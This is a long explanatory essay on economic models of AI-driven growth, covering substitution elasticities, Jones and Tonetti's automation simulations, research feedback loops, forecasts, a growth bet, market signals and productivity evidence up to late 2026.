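The last calculation, for researchers who share laboratories, uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which extra thinking can make up for missing equipment however scarce the equipment is. Real laboratories are less flexible. For example, a thousand AI analysts who share one freezer of tissue samples would soon run out of samples to analyse. Several economists have therefore built simulations in which plentiful work of one kind is a poor substitute for scarce work of another. Their results range from growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 to infinite output within six years.

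### Weak links

How much weak links hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, about which Davidson and Benjamin Jones disagreed. If a task's price falls by 1% relative to other tasks, firms' relative use of it rises by σ%. In the Cobb–Douglas function σ is 1, so a task that gets cheaper keeps the same share of spending. If σ is 0.3, halving a task's relative price raises its relative use by only 23%, so relative spending on it falls by 38%. If σ is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame.

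When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, so total output stays finite even with an unlimited amount of any one task. Kremer published a related theory, the O-ring theory, in 1993, the same year as his population model. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when that part gets cheaper, the rest can become more valuable.

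### The gain from automating some tasks

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti derive a formula for this gain in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂ and weights a₁ and a₂. Total output Y satisfies

Y^ρ = a₁ × Y₁^ρ + a₂ × Y₂^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the total equals that group's share of income. Call the first group's share s. If AI makes the first group infinitely productive, Y₁ goes to infinity and Y₁^ρ goes to zero, because ρ is negative. Y^ρ therefore falls to 1−s times its old value. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

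new output / old output = (1 / (1−s))^(σ / (1−σ))

About two thirds of American GDP goes to labour. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, so cognitive work's share of GDP, s, is one third. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs, σ, is 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive raises output by only 19% (Jones and Tonetti report 18%). Software earns about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would add less than 1%.

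Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a similar result from Jones's journal article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP again rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2.

These gains are so small partly because the formula leaves the replaced workers idle. In the first example, cognitive workers, manual workers and equipment each earn a third of income. If every cognitive worker took a manual job and did it as well as existing manual workers, manual labour would double and output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Many cognitive workers would be worse at manual jobs, so the true gain should be between these two figures, and closer to 48% once people have had time to retrain.

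Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that automating 90% of tasks with σ at 0.5 could raise output a hundredfold, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold increase. The other factor of ten comes from moving workers out of the automated tasks, so that each remaining task can have ten times as many people. With workers free to move, the exponent in the formula is 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ).

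The table shows output as a multiple of its starting value, in an economy where people did all the tasks at first.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, replaced workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, replaced workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

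A hundredfold gain would be enough for about 18 years of growth at 30% a year, and a 2.7-fold gain for less than four. In every case the gain is a one-time increase in the level of output, so growth slows again unless AI takes over more tasks. The hundredfold figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because it assumes that people can all do whatever work remains and that the economy has built enough machines to make the automated tasks practically free.

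### What is the right value of σ?

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 in the January 2026 version of their paper and at 0.3 in the March version. By July it was 0.2, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor. If a third of income is automated and the replaced workers stay idle, these values give gains of 50%, 19% and 11% respectively.

The evidence on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, comes mostly from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. One review of those studies reports an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these figures. When wages rise, a firm can automate whole tasks, so machines can replace workers more easily than one task can replace another.

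Evidence from computers also suggests that σ is not above 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but we can't tell from it whether σ is closer to 0.2 or 0.5. The share of income going to computers rose in the late 1990s, when firms were finding new uses for them. That share depends on both σ and how quickly computers take over new tasks, so σ is hard to infer from the share alone.

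### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti studied American private business from 1950 to 2023, and five industries over shorter periods, to estimate how fast tasks shift from people to machines. In their model, people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first but gains later because machines improve faster than people do.

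No government agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an AI tool from OpenAI, to estimate this. For each industry, they had it list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how much of each task machines were doing at different dates.

By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2%.

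Jones and Tonetti combined these rates with official productivity data and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. From this, they estimated that machines got better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. If machines had improved just as quickly but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

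For AI workers, this implies that the range of tasks they can do matters more than their number. A billion AI workers who could do only what machines already do would add little to output. This point comes from the economist whose model Cowen was criticising, and it is a better version of Cowen's objection to relying on headcount.

However, these estimates are sensitive to measurement error. If Deep Research overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the software industry, people would then have improved faster than machines, which is hard to believe. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. This will reveal random errors, but not a mistake that Deep Research makes every time.

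### Two simulated futures

The second half of the paper builds a simulation from this history. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, with r set to one third. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and some of the increase funds more research, which is also partly automated.

Jones and Tonetti ran the simulation with two sets of numbers. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. Jones's slides from May 2026 have slightly higher numbers for the same scenario, with growth of 2.6% instead of the 2.5% in the March version.

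In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 in the March version. Income becomes infinite before 2060, whether machines can eventually do every task or the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the later version that Bayesian Investor discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040 although σ is lower than in March, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too.

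The fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the normal American rate, as if every industry had already begun to improve like the computer industry. It is safer to read the result as an explosion about 40 years after that change, whenever it happens, than as a prediction of a specific year.

In both scenarios, Jones and Tonetti also simulated a version in which people always keep 3% of the tasks. Growth then speeds up for a while but eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how quickly people get better at their work. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by half a per cent a year. In the slow scenario, this outcome is indistinguishable from the others for the first 75 years.

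### How quickly AI takes over tasks

Their equations imply a rough rule for growth. If machines improve and multiply fast enough to keep their present share of income, income per person grows at about

x / (1−σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Any improvement in people's own abilities comes on top. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the rule gives about 2.5%, close to the actual record. The table applies it to faster automation.

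| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth, σ = 0.2 | Growth, σ = 0.3 | Growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 5.5% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 38% | 56% |

Explosive growth therefore requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.3. That is ten times the average rate since 1950 and four times the rate in the computer industry. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the required rate only from 19% to 12%. Within the range of σ that Jones and Tonetti have used, the speed of automation matters much more than σ.

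Bayesian Investor criticises the model on this point. The post predicts that AI will outperform people at every economically necessary task by about 2030, that general-purpose robots will arrive around the same time, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The post also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI completes increasingly long tasks.

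This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from the past, at least for office work. Single-purpose machines have to be invented one at a time, whereas a general-purpose AI can take over many tasks in the same year. But METR's measurements cover work at a computer, and the post simply asserts that the pattern extends to physical work. Bayesian Investor thinks robots now mainly need more computing, more data and ordinary hardware engineering. Even if that is right, factories would have to build hundreds of millions of robots before people's share of physical tasks fell far.

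Jones cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. The example shows how long the last part of a task can take to automate after machines can do most of it, but one slow case can't establish how quickly other tasks will be automated.

### Innovation aimed at the weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises the January version for containing nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised the model's basic parts ten years earlier. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas real firms would have enormous incentives to concentrate research on whichever tasks were holding everything else back.

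But firms have always had an incentive to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes the results. Coey's point would change the forecast only if AI makes it easier to redirect research, for example by letting a firm assign ten thousand AI engineers to a new problem in an afternoon. This seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, whose number would grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for much of this, because a machine that does a person's task counts as capital, and people can build as much capital as they can pay for. Calling some of that capital digital labour wouldn't affect growth unless the digital workers could do tasks that other machines can't. The disagreement is again about which tasks AI can do, and when.

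His other suggestions are harder to dismiss. AI may change how research works by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries or choose better experiments. That would raise φ or λ, which Jones and Tonetti hold constant. People also often work with AI on a task instead of handing it over. If better AI makes a nurse or an electrician more productive, the weak links get stronger even while people still do those tasks.

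The paper partly answers some of this. The March version, published 18 days after Coey's article, added the fast scenario, in which AI breaks with the past. Jones and Tonetti describe the two scenarios as extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture.

Jones and Tonetti also discuss new kinds of work, which their fixed list of tasks seems to leave out. They treat a new invention as a better way to do an old task, as when farmers replaced hand tools with an ox and plough, and later with a tractor steered by satellite. This works well for farming but less well for products that had no earlier equivalent. They say they tried a version in which people invent new goods and found that many of the results were similar.

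### If some tasks stay human

Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor forecasts that by 2030 AI will handle all of these wherever economic growth requires them. The post adds that exceptions such as professional sport won't hold up production. The next weak links would be inputs such as energy.

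Automation could support years of rapid growth even if people always keep some tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still do 19% of all tasks. If that fell to 3% and everyone moved to the remaining work, income per person would rise about 14-fold with σ at 0.3, even if machines' share of income stayed the same. This would be enough for ten years of 30% annual growth. If people kept 10% of the tasks, income per person would rise only about 2.5-fold, enough for three and a half years.

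So if some tasks still need humans, growth can't accelerate forever, but it could still be explosive for a decade. Growth over the next few decades depends more on how quickly AI goes from doing 81% of tasks to 97% than on whether it ever reaches 100%.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that improve by collecting data. If σ is low enough compared with how quickly extra data loses its value, their economy approaches full automation, even when tasks are poor substitutes. Machines improve at the next task to be automated about as quickly as at tasks they already do, so they keep taking over more tasks. This counts against the idea that weak links must leave people with a permanent share of the work. But the result holds only in the limit, so automating the last few tasks could take decades or centuries.

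### Does population still matter?

Population growth is still part of Jones and Tonetti's formula for long-run growth. Let Φ be the percentage by which income per person eventually rises, through new ideas and the automation they allow, when total output rises by 1%. Total output grows at the rate of income per person, g, plus the rate of population growth, n. So in the long run

g = Φ × (g + n), which gives g = Φ × n / (1−Φ)

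The formula applies when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero and Φ is below 1. In the slow scenario Φ is 0.95, so income per person eventually grows by 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year, and by 9.5% if the population grows by 0.5%. If the population stops growing, income eventually stops growing too.

The long-run growth rate depends very strongly on population, but the economy takes so long to approach that rate that this dependence is a poor guide to growth this century. The dependence also disappears if Φ exceeds 1, as in the fast scenario, where Φ is 2.06. Growth then explodes even with a constant population. The slow scenario is very close to this boundary. If capital's long-run share of income were 38% instead of 36%, and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.01.

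The choice of σ also affects which side of the boundary the economy is on. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation,

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1−σ)) / 3%

where 0.5% is people's own improvement and 3% is past growth in total output. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7%, Φ is about 1. With σ at 0.5 it is 1.3, and in the January version, which used that value, growth did eventually explode.

The returns to research, r, don't appear in this approximation. If r is lower, ideas must have accumulated more slowly in the past, and each one must have contributed more to produce the growth that happened. These two effects cancel, so uncertainty about r matters less here than in the simpler models with AI workers. But they cancel only if AI research has the same r as research in general, and there is good reason to think it doesn't.

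### Feedback between fields of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into fields that help each other. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The paper calls this a technological feedback loop. It works alongside the economic loop described earlier, in which higher output pays for more research.

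Automating research strengthens both loops. Growth becomes superexponential if together they are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, even if neither could do so alone.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how these feedback loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research, r in this field is 0.8, and 1% better software does the work of 1% more researchers. A 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, until the improvements fade out at a total of about 5%. Now suppose each 1% improvement also raises output enough to pay for 0.4% more computers to run the AI researchers. Research effort then rises by 1.4% instead of 1%, so each 1% improvement leads to a further 1.12%, and progress speeds up.

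Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite output.

Even if AI does only 5% of the research in a field, its contribution can matter when returns to research are high. For chips, r is about 5, based on the figure from Bloom and his colleagues. If AI does 5% of chip research and gets 1% better, chip performance eventually improves by about 0.25%, and those chips can run more AI. For the economy as a whole, where r is 0.32, the same change would raise TFP by less than 0.02%.

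This explains much of the gap between six years and Jones and Tonetti's 40. In their model, all ideas form a single stock with an r of one third, so software can't improve faster than other fields and speed up their progress. Coey makes the same criticism. A separate, faster loop for AI research seems more realistic, because software and chips have improved far more quickly than the rest of the economy.

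The two periods also start from different events. The six years begin once AI does every part of software research. Jones doubts that full automation will come easily. He writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If choosing hypotheses is a weak link, an AI that does 95% of software research may speed it up much less than one that does all of it.

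Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. This agrees with the rough rule above, that rapid automation produces explosive growth even when σ is low. The six-year figure therefore depends on fast automation, which is the assumption critics are most likely to dispute. Software can improve quickly inside a data centre, but enormous increases in output would still require factories, power stations and robots, and people would have to build the first ones of each at ordinary speed.

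### Letting investors choose

In many of these models, society invests a fixed share of its output. In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, investors instead decide how much to spend on computing. More computing and better software allow AI to do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and makes further investment more attractive. Spending too quickly is costly because chip factories take time to expand.

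Letting investment depend on expectations is more realistic than assuming a fixed saving rate, which ignores how expectations can speed up or delay automation. Investors who expect AI to do most work within a decade will spend heavily now, which makes it happen sooner, while doubtful investors will delay it by investing slowly.

But GATE also assumes that enough computing will eventually automate any task, so its users must choose how much computing full automation would take, which nobody knows even roughly. Whatever the value of σ, rapid growth begins within a few years if they choose a low figure and decades from now if they choose a high one. GATE is therefore more useful for working out what a given belief about AI implies than for choosing between beliefs.

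## Forecasts, market prices and the economy of 2026

With its default settings, GATE predicts that world output will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he didn't expect the American economy to average that rate over the next ten years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists GATE's prediction with thirteen others. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth for a decade. Most banks and official institutions expect between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

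Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In his calculation, AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. Labour is a bit under 60% of their total cost, so the whole economy saves about 0.7%. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would do every task within 20 years, and got growth of about 18% a year. Much of the gap between these forecasts therefore comes from different assumptions about AI and how fast firms will adopt it, and less of it from disagreement about economics.

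*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, shows this by putting different assumptions about AI into a single model. It assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
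| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +14% | +56% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Growth in the extreme scenario rises from 2% to 15.4% in under four years, almost entirely because firms hand over nearly half of cognitive work to AI and build the capital to run it. New ideas contribute very little, since research still depends on physical tasks that slow it down. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce hyperbolic growth under any assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* mentions that more than one outside reviewer thought it might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress. The scenarios are useful for estimating the level of output in 2030, but not for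 judging whether growth would keep rising afterwards.

Anthropic also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it. In the model, the typical answers imply growth of 5.3% a year, and the middle half of the results range from 3% to 10%. Professional forecasts are lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted that American GDP would stay close to its historical trend, but gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth substantially. The median economist and the median employee of an AI company both expected growth of 2.5% a year. Averages and medians therefore hide much of the disagreement, which is about how likely extreme outcomes are.

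### Why debate changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The organisers shared each side's arguments and rewarded people for predicting the other side's answers. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5% over the tournament, while the median AI expert's began and ended at 25%.

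The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI each spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The sceptic who wrote the essay took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth and concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. To raise someone's probability of explosive growth from 2.5% to 25%, evidence must be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Economic models can't provide such evidence, because the same model produces ordinary or explosive growth depending on its inputs. The essay's example is Jones and Tonetti's two simulated futures. People therefore fall back on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience almost unrelated to AI.

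This explanation is convincing on how fast the economy would grow if AI could do nearly all work. But the tournament's question also depended on whether AI will be able to do that work, and there is now better evidence on this. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since improved much faster than most people expected in 2022. That should raise both groups' forecasts, though it doesn't settle how much growth would follow.

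### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding. They still think that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They don't argue about 2080 or 2100. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy
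- people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively

A list of five conditions makes the outcome look improbable even if each one is likely. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, since AI that can automate research can probably automate much else. The last condition, explosive technology, is needed for growth to keep accelerating, but not for a few years of double-digit growth. In the Solow–Swan model, cheap enough AI workers produce 30% growth without any new ideas, and growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario passes 15% with almost none.

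Moll and Imas also say that AI is different from dropping a million new workers into the economy. Two of their conditions suggest why. A million people could take whichever jobs were short of staff, whereas AI adds labour only for the tasks it can do. People also spend their wages, which creates demand for what they produce. The first difference disappears if AI workers, with robots where necessary, can do everything an average person can. So Moll and Imas mainly doubt that such workers will arrive soon and spread quickly. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what would happen to growth once the workers arrived.

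Their baseline is also compatible with superexponential growth. If growth starts at 2% and climbs steadily, it has to reach about 7.5% after 15 years to average 4.7%, which is within their range.

### A bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026 Moll bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and three other people joined in. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

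MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The bet uses the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures and settles as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, or in early 2034 if none does. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate for that quarter decides. All amounts rise with consumer prices, and if MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

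At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, so one side puts the chance above 20% and the other puts it below. Anthropic's extreme scenario would narrowly settle the bet in early 2030. Its 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, which equals 16.6% in ordinary terms, and adjusting for population growth lowers that slightly.

Although the bet is a good test of whether growth will soon be very fast, it is a poor test of whether growth is superexponential. A single burst of automation could win it for MacAskill even if growth then fell back to 2%. If world output instead followed Roodman's hyperbola from a starting rate of 3%, growth would still be below 4% in 2033, and a similar path in the United States would win the bet for Moll.

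### Adoption, demand and regulation

Firms have been quick to try AI but slow to reorganise around it. Princeton (2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 executives by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors. About 70% of firms used AI, and about three quarters of the executives used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The executives reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

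EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports on research in which Imas and his co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at individual tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm. This distinction helps to explain how many firms can adopt AI while changing little about how they work. When an AI assistant drafts letters, somebody still has to decide what to write, check the draft and chase the reply. If AI could coordinate all of that, new firms could run mostly on AI workers from the start and compete with firms that were slow to change. The history of adoption in existing firms would then be a much less useful guide.

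Demand could limit growth even if adoption is fast. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total income from work in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Nearly all the extra buying would have to come from the owners of capital, from governments that tax them, or from firms investing in more capital. Economists generally don't expect total spending to collapse, because the income from every sale goes to someone. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Imas and Phil Trammell discuss why such a collapse is unlikely. But owners who doubt they will find customers may put off building factories, and the economy could easily lose several years of fast growth as a result.

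Erdil and Besiroglu respond to the objection about demand by pointing out that rich people already consume far more than average. This supports a large rise in the level of output better than it supports endless acceleration. They also argued in 2023 that the potential gains from AI workers would give governments strong reasons to allow them, and that regulation could stop growth altogether only if it held in every major country. They still considered the strength of the regulatory response one of the main unknowns.

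How much regulation would reduce growth depends on whether it slows AI or blocks it. In an International Monetary Fund study that Cunningham quotes, rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30%, assuming the rules halve AI's usefulness in the work they cover. Taking 30% off the 13 points that AI adds to growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would still leave growth of about 11%. A ban on AI in medicine or construction would reduce growth more, because spending would shift towards the sectors that the ban protected.

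Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that they were convinced explosive growth would come, but expected it in 2045 or later and found a sudden intelligence explosion implausible. Their view of the next few years therefore doesn't conflict with Moll and Imas's. One could agree with Erdil and Besiroglu about AI workers and still bet against 15% growth by 2033.

### What interest rates would show

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many investors expected rapid growth, lenders would therefore demand higher interest. A standard formula gives the interest rate after inflation, called the real rate, as

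real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

where ρ is people's impatience and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They noted that fear of human extinction should raise interest rates too, because there is no point in saving for a future one doesn't expect to see.

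Real interest rates on long-term US government bonds were around 2.5% in 2025. That is inconsistent with investors being confident of 30% growth in the near future, but consistent with their taking the possibility seriously. Suppose the 30-year real rate would be 2.5% if nobody expected explosive growth, and investors then put a 20% chance on growth so fast that the bond's payout would be worthless to them. The bond would still be worth 80% of its old price, because it would be as useful as before in the other 80% of cases. The lower price would raise its yield only to about 3.3%, and a 50% chance would raise it only to 4.9%.

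Government deficits, inflation risk and central banks can all move long-term rates by that much, and nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. Shorter-term bonds are more informative. A 20% chance of such growth within ten years would raise the yield on a ten-year bond from 2.5% to as much as 4.8%.

There are other reasons to doubt the inference. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates even if they expect the economy to boom. Investors may not have thought much about explosive growth, and the few who expect it can't easily correct the market, because a bet against long-term bonds may lose money for years before it pays off.

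Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the market's reaction more directly in a 2025 study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by looking at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas rising expectations of rapid growth should push them up. In a simple model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes. But there were few releases, and a disappointing model can lower expectations even if the technology is improving quickly. The result is decent evidence that those releases didn't convince investors that explosive growth was near, but it is little evidence of whether investors were right.

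Share prices are harder to interpret. A share's price is roughly its dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of dividends. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, the formula above makes that difference ρ + (θ − 1) × growth. When θ is 1, growth cancels out, because profits rise faster but investors discount them more heavily. When θ is above 1, faster expected growth lowers share prices relative to dividends. The high prices of chip and AI companies show that investors expect those companies to earn a larger part of total profits, but not that they expect total output to accelerate.

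### What had shown up by late 2026

American productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated that it rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He suggested that AI was beginning to raise productivity, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

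Most of the Federal Reserve's research attributes less of the recent pickup in productivity to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found only small effects on productivity so far and concluded that the pickup probably came from causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI. But they also found that adoption explains little of the national improvement, most of which comes from a few industries.

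Small effects in 2026 are only weak evidence against rapid growth later. In Anthropic's model, nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's figures fit the extreme scenario about as well as the modest one. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. Even then, a rise in productivity growth could reflect a level effect and fade once most firms have adopted AI. AI may well fit both exceptions that Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*: technologies that keep improving and inspire further inventions, and technologies that improve the process of invention itself.

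Data centres have affected GDP more visibly. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without those categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Matthew Yglesias objects to this kind of subtraction because, in a market economy, many of the same electricians and much of the money would have gone into other projects if nobody had built the data centres. Furman himself guessed that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

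This spending adds to output when the data centres are built, whether or not the AI in them proves useful. By itself, it raises only current output. It would matter for superexponential growth if the AI earned enough to pay for more AI, as in the models where output is used to fund AI workers. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. So far, much of the money has come from the firms' older businesses and from borrowing.

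The same figures provide a rough check on the price of an AI worker. At the $7,600 projected for late 2026, half of that year's investment would buy 50 million AI workers, more than a quarter of the American workforce, so the hardware may be nearly cheap enough for explosive growth. But output hasn't risen on anything like that scale. Many of the chips are training new models or answering consumers' questions, but the main reason must be that today's software can't yet do the whole of an average job, or needs far more computing to do it than the brain-based estimate assumes.

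Evidence on research is the most relevant to superexponential growth, but it is also the scarcest. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey of its engineers and researchers, they said they used its AI model, Claude, in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the tools have improved a lot since then. Because research also needs computing power, even a true 50% gain in every researcher's productivity would raise research effort by only 28%, assuming an exponent of 0.4 on equipment.

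A single increase of that kind has only a level effect. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists four possible outcomes if AI takes over the work of building AI: a singularity, a lasting increase in the pace of progress, a one-time boost, or just enough extra effort to keep progress going at its present rate. Surveys of how productive laboratory employees feel can't distinguish these outcomes, so the laboratories would have to publish yearly figures for how much progress they get from a given amount of computing and staff.
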